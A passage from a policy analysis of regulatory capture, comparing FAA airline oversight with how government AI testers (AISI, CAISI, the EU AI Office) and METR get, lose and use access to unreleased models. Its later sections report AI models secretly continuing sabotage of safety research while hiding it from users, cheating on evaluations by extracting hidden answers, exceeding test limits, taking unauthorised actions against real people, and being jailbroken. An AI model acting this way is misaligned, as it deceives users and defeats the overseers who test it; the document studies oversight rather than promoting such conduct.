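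Some reports also give the agency no new information. At Continental Airlines, an engine sucked in and killed a mechanic while pilots were carrying out a maintenance procedure. The pilots' report of the accident was accepted into the employee programme, even though federal investigators examine every fatal accident and would have given the FAA their results. An inspector complained that this defeated the programme's purpose, and Scovel's office agreed, but the FAA's guidance did not exclude fatal accidents.

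Leniency works when it brings the agency information it would otherwise lack, and when it reduces the penalty without leaving the danger in place. An airline can avoid a fine and still have to ground its planes and correct the cause. At Southwest, the maintenance inspector waived the fine but also let the planes fly and accepted a fix that didn't work.

The FAA's written rules already told inspectors to insist that an airline end a violation at once, report it before the FAA found out some other way, and correct its cause. But the maintenance inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without anyone's approval, so the person with the most to lose from a quarrel with Southwest decided whether it had met these requirements. If a second official has to approve each case, an inspector can refuse a bad one without seeming to break a personal understanding with the airline. This should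 lower q in the earlier condition, since the airline has less reason to blame the inspector. It should also reduce the damage if the inspector gives way, since the second official may still refuse.

The inspector general's office recommended such a second review, and checks that airlines had fixed the causes of their violations. The FAA agreed to both. It refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines, which would have given each inspector less reason to protect an airline's future cooperation. It only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns.

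Twelve years later the inspector general's office examined the FAA and Southwest again. It concluded that the agency had not effectively overseen how the airline managed safety risks, although FAA staff had raised concerns. According to AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'*, Southwest had flown 17.2 million people on more than 150,000 flights in planes that fell short of safety standards. A later internal FAA review also found that mismanagement and a lack of oversight had persisted through changes of managers and staff.

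## Who gives government AI testers their access and who can withdraw it

Most government testers of AI models can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and in 2026 it became clear that the US government can also stop a developer from giving them access. These testers lack the power of an FAA inspector, who can ground a plane with cracks even if the airline objects.

### Three government bodies

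The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to find out what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. According to an article published by CEPA, a think tank, AISI has evaluated more than 30 models but cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. The article's author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google's models are among those AISI tests.

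The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. By December 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put its funding for the year at about $15 million, a third of it borrowed from a government technology fund. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

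The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can demand access that the other two have to request.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | nearly $90 million a year | about $15 million in 2026 | more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not working on model safety |
| Basis of access | voluntary agreements | voluntary agreements | the AI Act |
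| Can it demand a model? | no | no | yes, under certain conditions |
| Can it stop a release? | no | no | the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules |

AISI and CAISI test and advise but do not license, so a developer can release a model without a good result from either. Their findings matter only if the developer, or somebody with more power than the testers, acts on them.

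CAISI has had trouble influencing the government. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the US government forced them offline in June 2026, but its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Its leadership has also been unstable. Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, complained to the commerce secretary that one head of CAISI was removed after four days in April and that the next resigned in July after three months. AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

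### From pledges to written agreements

AISI's access began with a legally non-binding agreement at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, but they left the details open. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had still not let AISI test their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

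At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of pledges. They promised to assess the risks of their models and to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, took part. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one in late April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledges. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that AISI had tested the model, but told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release.

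Both sides had reasonable arguments. The Bletchley agreement was meant to provide a warning before the public got a model, and testing after release cannot do that. But in the Seoul pledge, companies promised only to explain the part that governments played, not to give a government the model by any particular date. Google had also labelled the March version "experimental", so it could argue that the full release came later. The pledge is so loose that the developer decides what counts as a release, and nobody has the authority to overrule the developer.

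Written agreements made access more regular. CAISI's predecessor signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts, and tested models jointly with AISI before release later that year. By 2025 the two developers were also giving the government testers what AISI called "deep system access" to help them look for weaknesses in safeguards, according to Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. (Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.)

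In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms in outline:

- CAISI can evaluate models before and after their release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
- Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model is capable of when it does not refuse.
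- Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.
- CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The announcement also describes CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and its agreements as a way to encourage voluntary product improvements. An agency that acts as an industry's partner in this way may find it awkward to publish bad news about one of its companies. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

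AISI has its own agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to CEPA's article, early access to GPT-5 in 2025 allowed AISI to find more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model. In April 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public, AISI was the only body outside the United States given access to assess the model's safety. It published an evaluation within a week.

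Developers benefit from giving AISI access. It has found faults that their own staff missed, it knows things about national security that they do not, and its approval may reassure customers. These benefits give developers a reason to keep cooperating even after an unwelcome report. That reason is weaker when the report would delay a profitable release, which is also when the public most needs the test.

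### The American framework of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It instructed a group led by the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, to develop a "voluntary" framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

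Ten days later the Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice it took both models offline for everyone for 19 days. A Wall Street Journal reporter explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials worried users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The reporter knew of no earlier case in which the government had told a leading AI company to shut off a model.

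On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). About two weeks later, the administration approved a broad launch.

In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was ready in early August but gave no details of its contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that it covers tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and that the government invites developers to take part but does not require them to. Only the participating companies know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White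 House AI Rulebook*. In September, organizations from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to publish the framework.

In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the research appear where possible. CAISI did publish again, including a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, but every assessment NIST has listed since June is of a Chinese model. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI can test them without their developers' permission. The public has learned less about CAISI's findings on American models, which it can examine before release only with their developers'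 agreement.

The instruction to stop publishing came from the White House, which CAISI answers to, and there is no evidence that a developer asked for it. It would therefore be wrong to call this informational capture, but the effect on outsiders may be similar. A tester that reports only to officials cannot correct a developer's public claims, and nobody outside government can check whether it has softened its findings.

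### The White House and AISI, autumn 2026

The British institute depends on the same American companies, and in September it lost access to some of their models. The events became public in an order that made their cause hard to see:

- On September 9 Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. The model was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a set of American organisations.
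- On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.
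- On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, described the White House's instruction as the reason Anthropic had withheld the model. Anyone who had read only the first report would have blamed Anthropic, because the White House's request was not public then, although the company's announcement did mention that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Semafor also reported that on the day the refusal became known, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another outside institute, which would be unexpected from a company trying to avoid scrutiny. Studying influence by looking at who refused access can therefore mislead, because the company that refuses may not be the one that made the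 decision.

A senior American official defended the request in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), saying the government wanted to make sure American models were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official said the rule applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is consistent with the June order, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets as giving the US government exclusive access before any other trusted partner. However, the policy had not always shut out AISI, which assessed Mythos in April. Both OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that AISI found, but neither lists any found by CAISI.

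Even a temporary hold on access can defeat the purpose of early testing. Kelly (2026) had reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models before release, and they had been out for almost three weeks by the time of the reported reversal. AISI can test the public version once a model is on sale, but by then it is too late for the developer to fix a fault before anyone exploits it. AISI could not use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer, because only American organisations had access to it.

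The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites only the Telegraph for it, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded by publication. If the report is right, American developers may again share models with AISI without offending the administration. Sharing would still be voluntary, so AISI's access would again depend on the developers, and the White House could change its position again.

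A foreign government's veto alters the calculation that faced the chemical plant's inspector, who softened any finding worth less than 1.8 years of cooperation. Suppose AISI runs the same one-in-five risk of losing a developer's cooperation over a harsh report, but each year there is also a 20 per cent chance that Washington ends the access for good, whatever AISI reports. Next year's access is then worth only 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, of this year's, and the threshold falls to

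0.2 × 0.72/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.5.

So a tester whose access is already insecure has less reason to avoid offending a developer, but only if the US administration doesn't care what AISI finds. If a report that embarrassed the administration made a veto more likely, AISI would have to please both the administration and the developer. The official reason for the September request was security, which was unrelated to AISI's findings, but British officials have now learned that access can disappear for political reasons and that a minister may have to lobby to get it back.

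### Is American access still voluntary?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. In the article, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, he also asks whether the unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. He had made the case for the licensing claim at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The administration, he argues there, now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and it waited for approval before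 a full launch.

People with different politics have reached much the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is generally friendlier to the technology industry, describes the order as a de facto and involuntary system of preapproval. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

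An analysis in Just Security holds that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system by this order without authority from an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise concludes that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. A normal licensing system also gives applicants published criteria, a deadline with consequences and a right of appeal, all of which this one lacks. De Mooy notes that roughly 100 organisations have been allowed early access to new models, but that nobody has published how the government chose them.

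"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to releases in June and July, but it fits testers' access to models less well. The export controls let the government take a model off the market but did not oblige Anthropic to give testers anything. They did give the government a way to threaten developers. A developer deciding whether to let officials examine its next model now has to consider that it might lose weeks of sales if it refuses, even if no official says so. The inspector who softened findings without hearing a threat was in the same position, except that here the firm fears offending the government.

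American developers may agree with their own government's tests, and Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But they can no longer refuse without risk, so goodwill is a poor description of their cooperation. That risk ought to make American testers less anxious to please developers. CAISI may not benefit much, though, because only the White House and the Commerce Department's leaders can punish a refusal, while CAISI still has only its agreements. A well-connected company can also influence officials more easily when they make case-by-case decisions in private than when they have to apply a published rule. Several business leaders took part in the argument over Anthropic's models, according to Transformer.

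AISI's access is better described as a matter of goodwill, since Britain has not threatened to keep anyone's model off the market. Narayan said in October that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, but the legal changes Butcher reports concern how companies running critical infrastructure disclose security breaches, and would not give AISI a right to examine a model.

### What the EU can demand

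The EU compels developers to cooperate through its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026. The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level, so notice may be due well before release.

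The AI Office's powers work in stages:

1. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information about a model.
2. If the information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to give access, through its ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, and the Commission can ask for the source code.
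3. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither AISI nor CAISI can impose a comparable penalty.

It is not clear whether the Commission has yet used its power to demand access. The Act lets the office begin with an informal dialogue and doesn't require it to announce a request, so the lack of news since August is weak evidence either way. The power could influence developers without being used, as the regulator's ability to measure did in the model of soft capture. That depends on whether the office has staff who could carry out a demanding evaluation. Even if the office compelled a developer to provide access to a model, it might not get the engineers' help.

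The EU's power also has a geographical limit. The Act generally covers models that developers offer on the European market, so a model that only American organisations can use may fall outside it. If the US government told a developer to keep a new model within the country, as it apparently did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office might have no more right to examine it than AISI has. In April, before the Commission could enforce the Act, the AI Office did not have access to Mythos, while AISI received it by agreement despite having no legal power.

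## What AI developers can influence in a government test

A developer that has agreed to a government test could still influence the result. It chooses what to give the testers, answers their questions and may read their report before the public does. Other regulators have already encountered each of these forms of influence.

| Stage of the test | What the developer controls | How this could influence the result |
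|---|---|---|
| Supplying the model | Which version testers get, when and for how long | A weaker version or a short test finds less, like a pesticide maker's cheaper test |
| Setting it up | Which safeguards are on, and how much testers can see of them | Testers may miss flaws that better access would reveal |
| Showing records | Internal data and the model's written reasoning | The developer can withhold verifiable evidence |
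| Explaining the model | Who answers questions about training and use | Testers may rely on advice they cannot check |
| Publishing | Who may review the text, and how the developer summarises it | The developer can hold back findings, or testers may soften them to keep their access |

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and reviews developers' safety claims, is more open than AISI or CAISI about the terms it works under. It has no government powers, but AISI helps fund it and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it makes significant use of their models for free.

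### Which version, and for how long

Developers keep changing a model up to its release and sometimes afterwards, so a result applies only to the version that testers had. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, called Anthropic's model "a step up over previous frontier models". Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the model, which did better still. AISI reported that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. There is no sign that Anthropic had held the stronger version back to get a milder report. But the April result understated what the model would soon be able to do, and AISI could correct it only because Anthropic supplied another version.

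Testers also cannot easily tell which way a developer would want to push such a result, and they cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction. A pesticide maker wants its product to look harmless. An AI developer likewise wants its model to look safe, but it may also want the model to look powerful, since customers pay for ability. Looking too powerful became riskier after the American government forced two models offline in June 2026.

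The time a developer allows for testing matters as much as the version it provides. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers do one to two weeks of manual work, and the deepest tests can take several weeks. AISI named tight deadlines before release as a key challenge. A developer that allows only a week therefore limits testers to the automated stage, even if the results are worrying.

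Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and testers have a one-in-five chance of finding it on each day they look. They will find it about 49 per cent of the time if they have three days, and about 96 per cent of the time if they have fifteen. Someone who initially put the chance of such a flaw at 50 per cent should lower it to 34 per cent after three days without a finding, but to 3 per cent after fifteen. Unlike the testers, readers of the results can allow for this only if somebody tells them how long the testing lasted.

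Developers' accounts are uneven in how much they disclose about the timing of tests. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI states that four private organisations started attacking the safeguards on June 3, 2026, 23 days before the limited release and about five weeks before the general one. The card's passages on AISI mention early access and several rounds of testing but give no dates.

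### Safeguards and reasoning records

Testers need different access for different questions. They need a model's safeguards lowered to measure its abilities. To learn how hard the safeguards are to bypass, testers need them switched on and, ideally, need to see how they work.

METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and a version OpenAI calls "railfree". AISI got unusually good access to the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the automated monitor that blocks dangerous conversations, and could immediately see how the system had classified each attempt. Real attackers would have none of this access, but if AISI had found nothing without it, that would have been much weaker evidence that the safeguards were sound.

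Testing with lowered safeguards has its own risks, however. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that two outside testers had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test, partly because of how the tests had been set up. Such incidents are a good reason for developers to be more careful about access. But a developer that wants to avoid a hard test can also cite them as an excuse, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether its concern is sincere.

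The most valuable record may be the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would continue an effort already under way to sabotage safety research. It did so in about 1 per cent of trials, and in 76 per cent of those cases it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it in its messages to the user. Without the reasoning, a tester would have had to detect the sabotage from the model's actions. In a separate experiment, AISI found that monitors limited to actions were much less reliable.

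AISI saw the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the two older models it used for comparison, so OpenAI warns readers to treat some of the comparisons with caution. The older models continued the sabotage in 1 and 2 per cent of trials, which makes the new model look no worse, but AISI may have missed more cases in the older models because it could not see their full reasoning. A developer could distort a comparison in this way without withholding anything about the model being tested.

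### Explanations that testers cannot check

Some questions concern events inside the company that no test of the finished model can settle. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it asked the company to confirm the assumptions behind its conclusions. OpenAI gave assurances that:

- nobody had artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
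- OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

METR published a summary of these assurances and added, "We have not independently verified these statements". It partly tested the assurance about techniques by running the model with OpenAI's own Codex software, which seemed to work less well than METR's usual set-up. It had no comparable way to find out what had happened during training.

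OpenAI would risk little by giving these assurances falsely, but a specific written one could embarrass it if a leaked document or a former employee later contradicted it. Specific assurances therefore deserve somewhat more trust than vague ones. METR also set out which conclusions depended on the company's word, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI can discount those and keep the rest.

Testers become more dependent on such help when their own measurements fail. METR's main measure is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by cheating, which in METR's usage includes exploiting bugs in the test. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had found no higher rate of cheating in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely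 on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | about 11 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counts it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but a tester whose own test no longer gives reliable results has little basis for challenging the developer's figures. Under the model of soft capture, the quality of those figures may decline as a result.

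Closer contact can make up for some of this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An interview lets the reviewer ask the follow-up questions that Coglianese and colleagues value highly, but it also lets the company choose who answers them. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on this private evidence.

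### Who reads the report first

METR carried out both OpenAI evaluations under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone because of the GPT-5.6 review. But it warns that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

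METR published its report on GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, wrote that METR had removed some details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it sent to OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of the removals affected the conclusions.

These statements come from METR itself, which has an interest in appearing independent, though there is no particular reason to doubt them. However, they concern changes made after OpenAI read a draft, and a right of review can also influence how the draft is written. A researcher who knows that a company's lawyers will read a sentence may write it more accurately but also more cautiously. As with the chemical plant's inspector, this can happen without any threat, and comparing drafts would not reveal it. METR describes OpenAI's rights at the top of the report,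 so readers at least know that such influence is possible.

Confidentiality can also hide the fact that a test took place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and that they refer to such models by codenames. Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such precautions. Yet if a developer could stop a report after a bad result, and nobody else knew of the test, the public could infer almost nothing from the developer's silence, as in Dye's model. If a developer lists its outside testers in every system card, a missing tester is easier to notice.

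Most people will learn of a test from the developer's summary, if at all. When OpenAI summarised METR's report on GPT-5.6, it labelled the summary as its own, linked to the full text and disclosed the main problem, which was that the model's unusually high rate of cheating had made the measurement unreliable. It also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. It left out METR's comparison with other public models and METR's warning that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

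The summary is accurate but milder than the report. Readers can see this because METR published its own version. When a tester's findings appear only in a developer's document, outsiders can't make that comparison.

### Choosing the best of several private results

The best measurement of selective disclosure in AI testing comes from a commercial setting, the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site scores and ranks models by these votes, and developers advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a small group of companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

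Picking the best of many results inflates the score even if the versions are identical, because some will score higher by chance. If ten copies of the same model are each scored with a typical random error of 20 points, the best score will be about 31 points too high on average. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the site's scale means winning about 64 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal rival. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

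If the versions really differ in quality, a company that tests ten and releases the best has produced a better model, so part of the 100-point gain reflects real improvement. The size of the gain also depends on how much the simulated versions differ. The study shows that a ranking can mislead even when every vote in it is genuine, just as the glyphosate record could mislead even though nobody had forged a test.

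A government tester is harder to use in this way. AISI works on a model for days or weeks and knows how many versions it has received, so a developer could not easily run ten private trials and hide nine of them from the institute. But a developer could still commission work from several outside groups and describe only some of it. This would be the same kind of selective reporting that companies practiced on Chatbot Arena, and readers would need a complete list of the tests to detect it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, whose system card includes some clearly unfavorable results.

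### What CAISI publishes about Chinese and American models

If dependence on developers makes a tester quieter, it should be more outspoken about models it can examine without anyone's help. These include many Chinese models, whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CAISI has assessed several by name:

- It evaluated a group of DeepSeek models in 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It announced this under the title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.
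- Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but CAISI judged that it still trailed the American leaders.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests of April 2026.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was probably the most capable model with public weights at its release. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.
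- Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed well below the newest leading models on preliminary cyber tests, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released the model but had not yet published its weights.

The corresponding reports on American models are older. AISI's list of publications includes evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, both conducted jointly with its American counterpart. CAISI has tested many American models since then, but its findings tend to reach the public in other ways. It uses American models as the baseline in its assessments of Chinese models. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also records that in September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described on their own websites how CAISI and AISI had helped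 them find weaknesses.

This contrast is what informational capture would produce, but several other causes would produce it too.

Commercial secrecy is the most innocent explanation for CAISI's silence. An unreleased model contains trade secrets, and a developer will not lend it to an agency that might reveal them. A model with public weights has few secrets left to protect. Secrecy explains silence before a release better than silence after it, when CAISI could test the public version like any other customer.

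CAISI also acts on instructions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the first DeepSeek evaluation was a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal testing of frontier models from China. An agency with a small budget will naturally publish the reports its superiors have asked for. CAISI may also consider it dangerous to publish details of how an American model could help an attacker, particularly if other agencies took part in classified tests. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing for a time.

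Geopolitics probably plays some part. The American government wants other countries to buy American AI, and a model's adoption has little to do with its safety. Still, CAISI's findings on Chinese models do not look like propaganda. It reported that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models, and that its cyber abilities matched those of an American model released about four months earlier. AISI, which has less reason to favour American companies, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Any bias lies more in CAISI's choice of models to write about than in its findings.

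Comparing CAISI with AISI and METR helps to separate these explanations. AISI and METR also depend on voluntary agreements with American developers, and both have kept publishing assessments of those developers' models. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 concern American models and involved a partnership with the developer. The other three concern Chinese models and had no company involvement. METR's access therefore follows the same national divide as CAISI's publications, but METR has reported on both American and Chinese models.

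The American institute relied on voluntary access in 2024 too, but it published its results then. The administration, CAISI's priorities and the terms of its agreements have since changed. Dependence on developers is therefore not enough to explain why CAISI says so little about American models, and government instructions explain it better. Developers may have asked for confidentiality when they renegotiated those agreements, but no public evidence shows that they did.

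### Whether testers have softened their findings

No study shows that a government AI tester has softened a result to please a developer. To investigate this, researchers would need material that is rarely public, such as the testers' drafts, their correspondence with the developer, or results from a similar test by someone who did not need the developer's permission.

Research on capture in AI policy has relied on expert opinion instead. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about how industry might influence regulation. The number who named each channel was:

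| Channel of influence | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and shared culture | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

Managing information is the closest of these to informational capture, and about half the experts raised it. The interviews show where informed people see a danger but not how often it occurs, and they are more about policymaking than model testing. The American institute had only just signed its first testing agreements when the study appeared.

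There is better evidence that testers publish findings that are unwelcome to developers. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. It also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test. That incident was embarrassing for both AISI and Anthropic, and in October AISI published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during it.

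METR has criticised a developer's reasoning as well as its model. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement largely on evidence that appeared after the report, including its own tests. It published its original review next to an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company had claimed before anyone objected.

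Neither tester seems to have lost access because of such reports. Anthropic gave AISI a stronger version of Mythos Preview after the institute's frank assessment in April, though the company may not have minded a report that its model was exceptionally capable. METR's case is stronger evidence, because four months after it criticised the risk report, it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, on the day the company launched the model. AISI could not test that model before release, but that was because of the White House's request.

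These examples count against the idea that testers routinely soften their findings, or that developers routinely punish those who don't. They are less informative about borderline cases, because a tester that wanted to preserve its access would have reason to publish alarming results and leave out minor ones, and its record would look much the same. METR and AISI also work with companies that want a reputation for safety. A developer that cared less about its reputation might react differently to criticism, or never agree to a test.

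Testing has also led developers to repair their models, which suggests that testers do report bad news. AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards for many different dangerous requests, and AISI often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI improved the system between rounds, and by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the particular jailbreaks that AISI reported.

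It is harder to judge how well those repairs work. OpenAI reports that further fixes cut the success rate of the best universal jailbreak found by its own automated search from 10 per cent to zero, but it gives no such figures for any that AISI found. A developer can also block each reported method without removing the weakness that made it possible. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. OpenAI included that warning in its system card and released the model.

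## Ways to reduce a regulator's dependence and what they cost

AISI could not make OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 for further testing. A law could give testers the power to require such a delay. Governments can also punish false reports, take their own measurements, settle the terms of a test in advance, or get information from sources other than the firms they regulate. These remedies act on different mechanisms of capture, and some weaken one mechanism while strengthening another.

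### Making firms supply data and access

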